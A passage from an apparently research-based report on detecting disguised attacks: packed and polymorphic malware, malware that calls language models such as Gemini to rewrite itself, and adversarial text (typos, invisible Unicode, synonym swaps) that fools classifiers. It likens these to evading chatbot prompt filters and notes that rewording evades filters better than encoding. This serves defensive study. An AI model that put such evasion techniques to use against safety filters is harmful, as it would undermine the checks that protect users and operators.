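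The 31.5% is a share of low-entropy malicious files, although *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the share of all malware that uses low-entropy packing. It counts files rather than authors, and three malware families, Sivis, Unruy and Vobfus, make up 49% of the packed files, so the choices of a few groups may have a large effect on the figure.

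Most of the schemes were simple. About 85% of the packed files used substitution, 8% padding, 4% encoding and 0.3% transposition, while the other 2% fitted no known type. Padding and encoding lower the entropy of data, while transposition and the simplest substitutions, such as rot13, leave it unchanged. These schemes hide code less thoroughly than strong encryption would, so their designers gave up some concealment to avoid high entropy.

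Mantovani and colleagues also tried three popular tools that look for other traces. Detect It Easy, which searches for the signatures of known packers, found none in the whole collection, probably because the people who made these files had written their own packing routines. The signatures of the other two tools, PEiD and Manalyze, flagged unpacked files more often than packed ones. PEiD flagged 2.6% of the packed files and 13.1% of the unpacked ones, and Manalyze flagged 1.7% and 9.6%. Manalyze also has general rules about odd file structure, such as unusual section names, and these flagged 57.3% of packed files and 22.9% of unpacked ones.

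Finally, Mantovani and colleagues trained classifiers on every static feature (one readable without running the program) that fifteen earlier studies had proposed. At its best, a neural network missed 11.9% of the packed files and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the unpacked ones. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, wrongly flagged only 0.2% but missed between 29% and 33%. The paper concludes that even the best classifier found only 70% of packed files, which matches the random forest, but the neural network found 88.1%. Static traces of packing evidently survive in most of these files, even though entropy doesn't reveal them. Leaving out the entropy features changed error rates by little more than two percentage points at most.

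All the files in this experiment were malicious, so its false positive rates don't apply to ordinary software.

### Entropy thresholds on today's software

Li and colleagues measured those false positives in 2025. They applied two common thresholds to 6,038 system programs from Windows 7 and 11 and to 22,108 programs from SourceForge, a site for open-source software. They also tested 14,553 packed files from Mantovani and colleagues' collection. Depending on the test, a file counted as packed if the whole file, any section, or any 2,048-byte window reached the threshold.

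| Threshold and scale | Windows programs wrongly flagged | SourceForge programs wrongly flagged | Low-entropy packed files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, whole file | 2.0% | 16.6% | 99.97% |
| 7.0, section | 18.4% | 28.3% | 99.97% |
| 7.0, window | 25.3% | 42.5% | 30.6% |
| 6.5, whole file | 19.9% | 29.6% | 71.4% |
| 6.5, section | 38.9% | 45.4% | 44.3% |
| 6.5, window | 46.7% | 59.4% | 9.5% |

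The two figures of 99.97% are true almost by definition, since Mantovani and colleagues chose files that scored below 7.0 at those scales. The results for short windows are more informative. At the 7.0 threshold, scoring by window catches 69% of the low-entropy files, but it also flags a quarter of Windows programs and over 40% of those from SourceForge. A large program contains hundreds of windows, and a single dense table of data is enough to get it flagged. A perplexity filter that scores a prompt in short windows has the same problem, because each extra window is another chance for a false alarm.

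The false positive rate also depends on which harmless programs are tested. With an entropy threshold of 7.0 on whole files, it is about eight times as high for SourceForge programs as for Windows ones.

Li and colleagues also built a detector, Pack-ALM, that takes the order of bytes into account. It reads everything in a file as processor instructions, even the data. A small language model then classifies each stretch as real code, ordinary data or packed data. Shuffling code leaves its byte counts unchanged, but the result rarely makes sense as a series of instructions. Perplexity has the same advantage over letter counts in text because it also depends on order.

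On whole programs, the better of two versions wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless SourceForge programs. It caught 99.1% of files from standard packers that it had not seen in training, and 95.3% of the low-entropy files. An entropy threshold of 7.0 wrongly flagged 17.3% of the same programs. It caught 76.4% of the standard packed files and almost none of the low-entropy ones.

These results are strong, with two qualifications. Pack-ALM's training data included low-entropy packing, although from different programs. The malware authors also designed their files to evade entropy checks years before Pack-ALM existed, so the 95.3% doesn't predict how well Pack-ALM would do against an adaptive attack.

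Entropy is still used as a quick first check in 2026, but an entropy threshold alone detects packing poorly. Other static traces work much better, at least until attackers start removing them too.

### Harmless programs are packed too

Even a perfect detector of packing could not reliably identify malware, because software companies also pack their products to save space, hinder copying and make their code harder to study. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined files that a security company had analysed for its customers over about three years. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, as were up to 50% of the harmless ones, depending on the period. Both figures are lower bounds, because the company's tools may have missed some packing.

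At these rates, packing is weak evidence of malice. If 1% of all files are malicious, then by Bayes' theorem a packed file has about a 1.5% chance of being malicious.

Antivirus engines treated packing as much stronger evidence. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus tools flagged 564 of them, or 92%, as malicious. Users rarely meet a Windows system program packed with Themida, but legitimate companies do protect their software with it, and an engine that reacts to the packer will flag their products as well.

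In a larger test in February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues used each of ten packers to pack 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs, then submitted them to six engines that used machine learning on static features. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs. In all sixty combinations of engine and packer, the rate for malicious programs was within two percentage points of the rate for harmless ones, so the verdicts gave practically no information about whether a packed program was malicious.

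### How a classifier learns "packed" instead of "malicious"

A training algorithm adjusts a classifier until it makes few errors on the training examples, and the classifier can use any feature that separates malicious programs from harmless ones. If all the malicious examples are packed and none of the harmless ones are, the classifier can label every example correctly by detecting packing. Training won't correct this, because the examples include no harmless packed programs for the classifier to mislabel.

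Aghakhani and colleagues showed this with a classifier trained on 3,956 harmless unpacked programs and 3,956 malicious packed ones. On new examples of the same two kinds, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless programs and missed 3.8% of the malicious ones. It wrongly flagged 23.4% of harmless packed programs. A test set built like the training set would not have revealed this problem, because it would have contained no harmless packed programs.

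The choice of packer can mislead a classifier in the same way. In another experiment, some packers appeared only on harmless training examples and others only on malicious ones. When the researchers swapped the packers in the test, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.6%, far below the 50% of random guessing. The classifier had learned to recognise packers, which is easy, since a separate classifier trained to name the packer was right more than 99.9% of the time.

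In a test with nine packers in equal proportions, adding harmless packed programs to the training data cut the false positive rate on packed programs from 99.8%, when none of the harmless examples were packed, to 16.0%, when all of them were. This works because most packers leave parts of the original file unchanged, such as some header fields and the start of embedded resources. These parts differ on average between harmless and malicious programs, but they have little to do with what a program does.

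They also differ from one packer to the next. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the classifier on each of the nine packers after training it on the other eight. The three highest false positive rates were 83.06% for kkrunchy, 47.49% for PECompact and 43.65% for tElock. The other six ranged from 5.2% to 17.4%, so a classifier can often handle an unfamiliar packer, but nobody knows beforehand which ones it will fail on. The researchers attributed part of the problem to kkrunchy's removal of version information that most other packers keep. A classifier trained on all nine packers missed about 42% of packed malware collected from real use.

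A packer can also remove nearly all of these remnants. The researchers wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program, then trained and tested a classifier on its output. Accuracy was still 72.7%, because the harmless programs in the collection were larger on average and encryption doesn't hide size. When the researchers excluded file size and overall entropy and chose features from a balanced sample, accuracy dropped to 50%, the same as guessing, as expected from the data-processing inequality.

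Mohammed and Zhang's *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It reused Aghakhani and colleagues' collection, varied the share of harmless programs that were packed from none to all, and examined which features its classifiers relied on. When no harmless programs were packed, the most important feature was usually a short byte sequence that a common compiler produces. In one run, it occurred in 3,018 of 4,396 harmless programs but only 339 of 4,396 malicious ones, because packing had hidden it in the rest. Once some of the harmless programs were packed, the classifiers switched mainly to traces of digital certificates, which companies use to sign their software.

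Mohammed and Zhang judged that at least 85% of the most important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour, though that figure depends partly on how they sorted the features by hand. A missing certificate is reasonable grounds for some suspicion, even if it doesn't show what the program does. But it is an unreliable basis for a verdict, because some malware, including Stuxnet, has carried valid signatures.

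A guard model for chatbots could go wrong in the same way. If base64 appears in its training data only in attacks, it may learn to flag all base64.

### Running the program to see what it unpacks

Defenders can also let the program unpack itself. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) argues that even advanced static scanners can't reliably tell whether a packed file is malicious until it has been unpacked or run in an emulator. Strong encryption doesn't prevent this inspection, as long as the program can decrypt itself in the test environment.

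An analyst runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that resembles a normal computer, and monitors the program's memory. When the program begins to execute bytes it wrote earlier, the sandbox takes a snapshot of that memory. If the snapshot differs from the stored file, the program was packed, and a scanner can examine the restored code. The analyst can also record what the program does next, such as which files it opens.

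The main drawback of running each program is the time it takes. Mantovani and colleagues allowed each program up to 40 minutes. A further analysis to identify each packed file's scheme took about 90 minutes per file, or some two and a half years of machine time for all 14,583. Aghakhani and colleagues report that VirusTotal received more than 680,000 new files a day. Running each for 40 minutes would keep nearly 19,000 virtual machines constantly busy. A fast static check is therefore still useful for choosing which files to run, like the first stage of a two-stage guard, even if it makes too many errors to be used alone.

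Malware can also evade analysis by checking whether it is in a virtual machine and doing nothing suspicious if it is. Some packers restore only a small piece of the program at a time, occasionally a single instruction, so the complete code is never in memory at once. Other programs crash because a file or setting is missing.

Such failures can be hard to notice. Aghakhani and colleagues used several signature tools and two systems that run programs, and still found no packing in 5,752 malicious files. They inspected a random 20 of these by hand, and 18 contained an unpacking routine. Li and colleagues found 1,484 files in Mantovani and colleagues' collection that were labeled "not packed" but unpacked themselves in a sandbox. If all of these were among the 46,295 files used to calculate the share of packed files, that share would rise from 31.5% to about 35%.

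Unpacking a file takes less work when the packer is known. According to *PackHero* (2025), a tool that identifies the packer can often reverse the packing without running the program, whereas a tool that only detects packing can't. This depends on identifying the packer correctly. Zhong, Qian and colleagues tested seventeen tools, including Bintropy, in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026). On average, the tools recognised 63.6% of packed files as packed and named the correct packer for 44.8%. For one file packed with Themida, different tools named three other packers, and Bintropy reported no packing.

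Zhong and colleagues raised detection of packed files to between 99.0% and 99.5% by combining the tools' rules with checks taken from unpacking programs. They labeled each file by testing which unpacking program worked on it, a sensible method for a large collection. But the test therefore leaves out packers that no available program can undo, and the repaired tools use some of the same logic that supplied the labels. Detection of custom packers is probably lower.

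### What collections of caught malware can show

Most of these measurements come from files already identified as malicious. Researchers can use such files to prove that a disguise is in use. For example, Mantovani and colleagues found thousands of low-entropy packed files, which refutes the assumption that low entropy means no packing. Researchers can also compare several detectors on the same files.

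A collection of malware that engines have already detected is an unreliable guide to how common a disguise is among all attacks. Every file in Mantovani and colleagues' collection had been caught by more than 20 engines, so packed files that fooled most engines were left out. Engines that react to packing may also flag harmless packed programs, which then enter the collection as malware. The first error makes packing look rarer than it is, the second makes it look more common, and we can't tell from the collection which is larger. Developers who train new classifiers on the engines' labels pass these errors on.

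Cleaning the data introduces a further bias. Aghakhani and colleagues dropped 4,113 files because their sources disagreed about whether the files were malicious, and 6,898 because they couldn't be sure whether the files were packed. This made the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removed many of the files that a detector would have been most likely to misclassify.

A caught file also doesn't show how well its disguise worked. All 50,000 low-entropy programs were eventually caught, but some may have gone unnoticed for months first. Suppose attackers release 1,000 files with each of two disguises, and scanners catch 900 with the first and 100 with the second. A collection of the caught files will contain nine times as many with the first disguise, although attackers used both equally often and the second worked far better.

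## Polymorphic code: what stays detectable when every copy differs

A fixed signature works only if something stays the same from copy to copy, so malware authors use tools called engines to make every copy different. The most detailed measurements of these engines concern shellcode, a short piece of machine code that an attacker inserts into a running program through a flaw in how the program handles input. Shellcode arrives among ordinary requests, much as a disguised prompt does.

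### Encrypted, polymorphic and metamorphic code

In encrypted code, the attacker encrypts the malicious part with a new key for each copy and attaches a short decoder to decrypt it. The decoder stays the same, so a signature of it matches every copy. Polymorphic code varies the decoder as well, for example by reordering its steps or adding instructions that do nothing, but the same malicious code still appears in memory once the decoder has run. Metamorphic code needs no decoder, because a tool rewrites the whole program with different instructions that do the same job.

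The bread question can be disguised in each of these ways. Someone could send it in a cipher with a new key each time, but always begin with the same sentence explaining how to decode it. If they also reworded that explanation each time, the message would be polymorphic. A metamorphic version would drop the cipher and reword the question itself, for example by asking how to make a loaf.

*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) describes automatic rewriting as generally hard to implement. Their longer 2009 version of the study reports that encryption had proved more effective in practice. With encryption, the attacker has to vary only the decoder, which is typically 30 to 50 bytes out of several hundred or several thousand. The decoder is also the hardest part to disguise, because it must be working machine code when it arrives.

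A new key defeats a signature of the encrypted part, but the bytes still look random, as in a packed file, so they stand out in traffic to the many web servers that receive mostly readable text.

### How much the copies vary

Song and colleagues used six engines to encode one piece of shellcode 10,000 times each, then compared the decoders. They treated a decoder of n bytes as a point with n coordinates, each between 0 and 255, so that an engine's output forms a cloud of points. Their first measure, variation strength, is the cloud's average spread:

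variation strength = (1/n) Σ √λ

Each λ is the variance along one of the cloud's main directions (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix), so √λ is the standard deviation in that direction. Identical copies score zero. Uniformly random bytes should score about 73.9, and Song and colleagues measured 73.74.

Their second measure, propagation strength, is the average distance between two decoders after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. An engine that only rotates the same bytes therefore scores low. The measure also falls in proportion to the share of byte positions that never change. Song and colleagues multiplied the two measures and divided the product by its value for random bytes.

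| Source of the decoders | Variation strength | Score relative to random bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ADMmutate | 68.76 | 0.91 |
| CLET | 53.00 | 0.63 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 53.24 | 0.62 |
| Jumpcall additive | 44.62 | 0.42 |
| Fnstenv mov | 15.70 | 0.09 |
| Call4dword | 14.62 | 0.07 |
| Random bytes, half the range | 36.90 | 0.50 |
| Random bytes, full range | 73.74 | 1.00 |

These scores are a poor guide to how easily a detector could catch each engine, because an average can be high even if one part of the decoder never changes, and a signature needs only that part. CLET scored 0.63, but at its default setting every decoder contained the same nine-byte sequence, which would almost never occur by chance, so one signature would catch them all. Shikata Ga Nai scored higher than random bytes drawn from half the byte range, although its decoders fell into roughly three recognisable groups.

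ADMmutate's decoders had the least in common, sharing only four bytes, which Song and colleagues judged too few for a signature. A given four-byte sequence turns up about once in every 4.3 gigabytes of random data, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection carries in about six minutes.

### Whether one model can cover them all

The fixed parts differed from engine to engine, so a signature for one engine didn't help detect the others. Song and colleagues looked for something that all decoders might share. Starting from about 45,000 known examples, they searched for ten-byte sequences that modify themselves when run. After several weeks they had found roughly two million, and new ones were still turning up as fast as before. Apart from two byte values that were probably padding, the byte frequencies were close to those of random noise. They concluded that polymorphic behaviour is "too greatly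 spread and varied to model effectively".

The search's two million sequences are a tiny sample of the about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte sequences, so their spread doesn't show that self-modifying code fills the space. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that these sequences have fewer constraints than full decoders. Their estimate that 30-byte decoders could require up to 2²⁴⁰ signatures counts every possible 30-byte string, most of which may not decode anything.

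Even a small fraction of that number would still be far too many signatures to store, but defenders can recognise decoders by their behaviour instead of their bytes. Song and colleagues' search program ran each candidate in an emulator, a simulated computer, and identified all two million sequences by checking only whether the code changed memory close to itself.

### A profile of normal traffic

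Song and colleagues recommended modelling normal content instead, because one organisation's legitimate traffic is far more regular than the range of possible attacks. An early detector of this kind was PAYL, which Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo published in 2004. PAYL learns how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in a server's normal traffic and how much that frequency varies, then measures how far a new message departs from the profile. If the byte values are treated as independent, the distance it uses, called the Mahalanobis distance, can be written in squared form as

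distance² = Σ (x − μ)² / σ²

Here x is the share of the message made up of one byte value, μ is that value's average share in normal traffic, σ is its standard deviation, and the sum runs over all 256 values. Suppose the letter "e" normally makes up 10% of a message, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If it makes up 12% of a message, it adds only 4 to the sum. Suppose another byte value normally makes up 0.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. In encrypted data every value makes up about 0.39%, so this one value adds about 1,400.

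Changing the key changes the encrypted bytes, but each byte value still appears nearly equally often, so every copy differs from the byte-frequency profile of the server's normal traffic by about the same amount. A server that receives many compressed images would have a flatter profile, so encrypted code would stand out less there.

A byte profile can also register changes that entropy misses. Rot13, for example, gives "r" the frequency that "e" normally has.

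### Looking different and looking normal

In 2006, Prahlad Fogla, Wenke Lee and colleagues showed that attackers could shape polymorphic code to match a profile of normal byte frequencies closely enough to avoid detection. Researchers call this a blending attack. Polymorphism hides code from signatures by making every copy different, whereas blending hides it from byte profiles by making it resemble normal data. A byte profile may still flag every polymorphic copy that hasn't been blended, and a signature can catch a blended copy that is resent unchanged once someone has analysed the first.

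An attacker who faces both kinds of detector has to avoid matching stored samples and avoid looking unusual. The same applies to prompts. A role-play prompt copied from a public forum may read like ordinary fiction, but a filter that has stored its text can recognize it. A request in a newly invented cipher matches no stored text but looks odd. Fresh wording in ordinary language can avoid both the match and the oddness, which is one reason rewording is harder to detect than encoding.

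Blending is difficult because the attacker has to know or estimate the profile, and the decoder still has to run after any change. Song and colleagues warned that traffic may be similar enough across sites for an attacker to prepare elsewhere, and they advised defenders to keep their profiles secret.

Fogla and Lee also proved in 2006 that finding a blending attack is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This gives defenders limited protection, because the theorem concerns the hardest cases and an attacker needs to solve only one case, perhaps an easy one. Detection can be NP-complete too. Diomidis Spinellis proved this in 2003 for reliably identifying metamorphic viruses of limited length, but antivirus programs still catch many of them.

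### Longer sequences, secret tests and emulation

A profile of single bytes ignores their order, so a page of English would still fit it if someone shuffled the letters. Anagram, a successor to PAYL that Wang, Stolfo and Janak Parekh published in 2006, stores short byte sequences from normal traffic and measures what share of a new message's sequences are not among them. If it stored five-letter sequences from ordinary English, hardly any from the shuffled page would match. Replacing even one letter in running text can create five sequences that aren't stored, since each letter belongs to five.

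To pass, a blending attack has to build its message largely from sequences that the server has already received. This is much harder than matching 256 frequencies, but it also makes the detector harder to train. There are about 1.1 trillion possible five-byte sequences, and no sample of traffic contains all the legitimate ones, so a customer who writes in a new language could raise an alarm.

Anagram can also divide a message at random into parts and score each one separately. The attacker doesn't know the division, so a message that looks normal as a whole may still contain a part that looks abnormal. Keeping the division secret protects a detector even if the attacker knows how it works, as long as repeated attempts don't reveal the division.

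An alarm can lead to a closer check instead of a block, as in two-stage guards for chatbots. Song and colleagues describe the shadow honeypot, a system that sends unusual requests to a closely monitored copy of the application. If the request is harmless, the copy answers it and the user only waits a little longer.

The closer check can also use emulation. In 2006, Michalis Polychronakis, Kostas Anagnostakis and Evangelos Markatos proposed running incoming network data as if it were machine code and looking for the behavior of a decoder. A decoder has to read the encrypted code and produce a decrypted version, even when its bytes differ from copy to copy.

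A rule for recognising the decoder's behaviour can still be too narrow. Song and colleagues' main test counted code that reads a nearby memory location and writes to the same location within the next four instructions. They note that some polymorphic code may not overwrite itself in place, and such code could escape the test. Metamorphic code has no decoder, so a defender has to watch for harmful actions, such as disabling antivirus software.

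### Malware that uses language models

Language models can rewrite a program on request, which could make metamorphic code much easier to produce. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an early attempt, the PROMPTFLUX malware, which the group identified in June 2025. Its author designed it to request new code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software, and one variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the author had disabled the function that would update the program, and Google found that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

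Varying code this way creates new traces. PROMPTFLUX has to contact Gemini, and the hourly variant's prompt required every new version to keep the same access key and the logic for the next rewrite. Google's researchers found the malware by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that called Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Many harmless programs also call Gemini, so the call justifies inspecting a file but isn't enough to justify blocking it. Cisco's security researchers have since released CAIRN, an open-source framework for finding malware that uses AI, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*.

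Other malware described as AI-enabled does not rewrite itself. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian government-backed attackers used against Ukraine, obtained commands from a language model while running. According to the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, HONESTCUE gets the code for its second stage from Gemini and runs it in memory, so that stage leaves no file to scan. Google suspected that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE.

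The word "polymorphic" can mislead. The comments in Slopoly, a script that The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, call it polymorphic, but IBM found that it can't modify its own code while running. The tool that builds Slopoly may give each copy different function names and settings, but IBM calls that standard practice.

Attackers have also used language models to make code look normal. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* examines CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used in attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless filler code that a language model wrote. LONGSTREAM's filler checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, and it is odd to repeat such an ordinary check so often. CANFAIL contains comments explaining that certain blocks of code are unused. A more careful author could remove both traces.

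Malware doesn't have to rewrite itself to evade signatures if a language model writes a new program for each attack. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attacker who used a one-off script to map a company's network. Defenders had no earlier copy to take a signature from. The rest of the intrusion followed a familiar pattern, with stolen login details and a remote desktop connection, which gave defenders other behaviour to look for.

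The broadest count comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, including ordinary malware that used an AI brand as bait. Only 12 appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products detected all 12 with existing methods, including behavioural analysis and entropy.

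That is good evidence that these 12 samples did not affect detection, but it is only weak evidence about malware that rewrites itself. Unit 42 searched for the samples by hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, so the search would miss rewritten versions. Its data from customers' computers also ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX.

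## Experiments on altered text before chatbots

Text classifiers are programs that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews or toxic and acceptable comments. In the late 2010s, researchers began to mislead these programs by altering a text slightly until the classifier got it wrong, although a person would still read it the same way. For example, a person who reads that a film is "beuatiful" still knows what the reviewer thought of it. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example.

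In these experiments, the classifier corresponds to a prompt filter and the human reader to the target model. The classifiers were small (RoBERTa, one of the largest, has 125 million parameters), so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The traces have stayed more relevant, because many of them come from the change to the text and do not depend on the classifier.

The typo in "bkae bread" leaves a string that no dictionary contains. A Cyrillic "а" in "bake" has its own character code, which a program can find with certainty. In "how to broil a loaf", every word is in the dictionary and every character is ordinary, so the only trace is an odd choice of words.

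### Misspelled words

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested how much a single typing error could mislead BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They tried every way of adding, dropping, swapping or mistyping one letter inside a longer word, and kept an edit if it changed the model's classification. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit and to 24.6% with two. It could fall below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because the search selected edits that caused errors. In a check of 50 misspelled reviews that the model had misclassified, people could still recognise the original opinion in 48.

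The defence was a second model that reads the text first and predicts the intended words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. It then uses the surrounding words to predict which word fits. In the most robust version, the model replaces any word it can't recognise with a neutral word such as "a". With this version, swapped letters no longer reduced accuracy. Against the worst single edit of any type, accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary spell checker and 47.0% for a classifier trained on misspelled examples.

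The most accurate word recogniser was not the most robust. A version that consulted a larger vocabulary got 6.9% of words wrong, against 10.6% for the version with the neutral word, but it restored accuracy to only 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain that a recogniser is less robust when an attacker can make it produce more distinct outputs. If it turns most strange spellings of a word into the neutral word "a", an attacker who tries a hundred of them gets nearly the same result each time. By the same reasoning, normalising prompts works best if it maps many variants to one.

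Correction also changes harmless text, which lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two percentage points. In a test of deciding whether two sentences meant the same thing, accuracy on 200 pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser changed unfamiliar names.

This defence repairs text without flagging it, but the amount of repair can serve as a trace. *Modeling the Attack* (Sai Teja, 2025) describes a detector of AI-written text that converts its input to a standard form, measures how much the text changed, and gives that measurement to the classifier. A prompt filter's threshold would have to allow for the typing mistakes people make on phones.

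*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) states that defences of this kind made misspelling attacks less relevant, and tries to make the attacks relevant again.

### Characters that nobody sees

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied changes to text that, unlike misspellings, readers can't see. These changes use Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. Some Unicode characters look alike, some have no width, and others control the direction of writing or delete a neighbouring character on screen. A person sees the same sentence as before, but the classifier receives different numbers. Inserting hidden characters into a short insult lowered one classifier's estimate of the likelihood that it was toxic from 96.8% to 8.2%.

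Replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet damages a classifier's input more than replacing a word with a synonym, and it is also the easiest kind of change to detect. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike letters on a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text. The detector missed 13% of the texts when about 15 letters were replaced in each, and 41% when about 60 were replaced. English words rarely contain Cyrillic letters, so a simple rule that flags words with mixed alphabets could catch all of these texts, including the ones the detector missed.

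Boucher and colleagues suggest removing certain characters before the tokenizer sees them, mapping look-alike characters to a single letter, or turning the text into an image and reading it back with character recognition. They warn that some applications can't use every defence. An Arabic newspaper that quotes an English phrase needs the codes that control reading direction, and Persian spelling uses a zero-width character. A rule that turned every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one would corrupt Russian. The operator therefore has to know which languages its customers write in, but detection is otherwise close to solved.

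Senders can still use invisible and look-alike characters where nobody checks for them, as spammers have done in email. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that these characters arrive intact in text messages and display normally on Android and iOS.

### Replacing rare words to see what happens

Synonyms leave a weaker trace, but automated searches for them tend to choose words rarer than the originals, which a detector can use. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that such searches removed with their replacements. In the two most sophisticated attacks on RoBERTa, the replacements were typically between 7 and 16 times rarer in the classifier's training data. A likely reason is that a classifier has seen few examples of a rare word and is more likely to misjudge it.

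The detector reverses the substitution and checks whether the verdict changes:

1. It counts how often each word occurs in the training data, and marks the words in the new text that fall below a frequency threshold.
2. For each marked word, it collects synonyms from a thesaurus, along with words that occur in similar contexts. It picks the most common candidate and substitutes it if it is more common than the original.
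3. It runs the classifier on both versions of the text and compares the probabilities of the label that the classifier first chose.
4. It flags the text if that probability has dropped by more than a second threshold, γ.

In symbols, the detector flags a text X with predicted label y if

P(y | X) − P(y | X′) > γ

where X′ is the version with common words.

RoBERTa classified one review in the experiment, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", as positive with a probability of 99.9%. The attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the altered review as negative with a probability of 56.3%. The detector marked the two rare words and happened to replace them with the original ones. The probability of "negative" fell by 0.56, to about 0.1%, so the detector flagged the text for any threshold γ below 0.56.

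Mozes and colleagues tested the method on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDb (whole reviews). They attacked all 1,821 test sentences from SST-2 and 2,000 reviews from IMDb in four ways. They chose γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of unaltered texts in a separate validation set. On the test texts, it flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDb reviews and 11.4% of unaltered SST-2 sentences. F1 ranged from 82.3% to 91.4% on IMDb and from 67.7% to 80.3% on SST-2. With γ set for false positive rates of 1% and 5%, the detector caught 33.6% to 90.0% of attacks on IMDb and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2.

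Those F1 scores come from tests with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. If 1 review in 1,000 were altered, only about 1% of the flagged IMDb reviews would be altered ones, even at the best detection rate of 92.0%.

The false alarms show how crude the replacements can be. In one unaltered review that mentioned a Tony Hawk skating video, the detector replaced the skateboarder's name with "kevin pitch". Together with other replacements, this changed the review's classification from negative to positive. In another review, it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree". Specialist writing often contains rare words, so a detector like this would probably raise more false alarms on medical or legal questions than on film reviews.

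The detector also misses substitutions that use fairly common words. In one review, an attack changed "old" to "ancient", which was common enough for the detector to leave alone. In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to synonyms as common as the original words. This made the attacks much less effective, at least for those that draw on a thesaurus, because they had fewer words to choose from.

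The method has held up reasonably well on the type of attack it was designed for. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) retested it on thesaurus substitutions in four datasets, with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. The detector's accuracy was between 82% and 92% in 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and classifier, and 63% in the other. Rusert also showed that someone can edit a text so that it sets off the detector but the classifier still labels it correctly. Such false alarms would waste moderators' time and teach them to ignore the detector.

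### Measuring how unusual a whole text is

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) measures how unusual a whole text is, using the classifier's internal representation of it, rather than the frequency of individual words. A classifier such as BERT converts a text into a list of 768 numbers before assigning it a category. The researchers reduced this list to 100 numbers and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the values for ordinary texts in each category, ignoring outliers. The detector flags a text if its numbers are improbable under that distribution. It needs no examples of attacks, but it requires access to the classifier's internal values.

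They also published a benchmark of ready-made attacks, so that others could compare detectors on the same texts. It covers four datasets, four attacks and four classifiers. In 30 combinations that they tested, the density detector had the highest AUROC in 29. These are some of the detection rates for attacks on BERT, at a false positive rate of 10%:

| Texts and source of the new words | Perplexity | Word frequency | Density |
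|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, thesaurus | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| IMDb, language model | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| SST-2, thesaurus | 29.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% |
| SST-2, language model | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

The word-frequency detector did much worse when a language model proposed the new words. Such a model proposes words that fit the context, which tend to be less rare than the odder words in a thesaurus. Perplexity, measured with the early language model GPT-2, was inadequate in every test. Every detector did worse on SST-2, whose median text has 16 words, than on IMDb, whose median text has 161. A short text may contain too little evidence, which matters for chatbots because many prompts are short.

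A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a chatbot, and Yoo and colleagues call for a stricter standard as detectors improve.

### Newer detectors and text rewritten by language models

Later detectors replace word frequency with a better measure of whether a word fits. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model originally trained to spot words that another model had swapped into a sentence. The detector hides the most suspicious words and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. The principle is the same as in frequency-guided substitution, but a common word can now count as suspicious if it is out of place. Zhu and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors on four attacks, all of which replace individual words.

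A language model can also rewrite the entire text. A detector of this type may then find nothing, because no original sentence remains for a replaced word to clash with. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) showed that language models can produce versions that read naturally, keep a similar meaning and still mislead other language models used as classifiers. The retests by Rusert and by Zhu and colleagues don't include such rewrites, so we can't judge from them how well the detectors would catch them.

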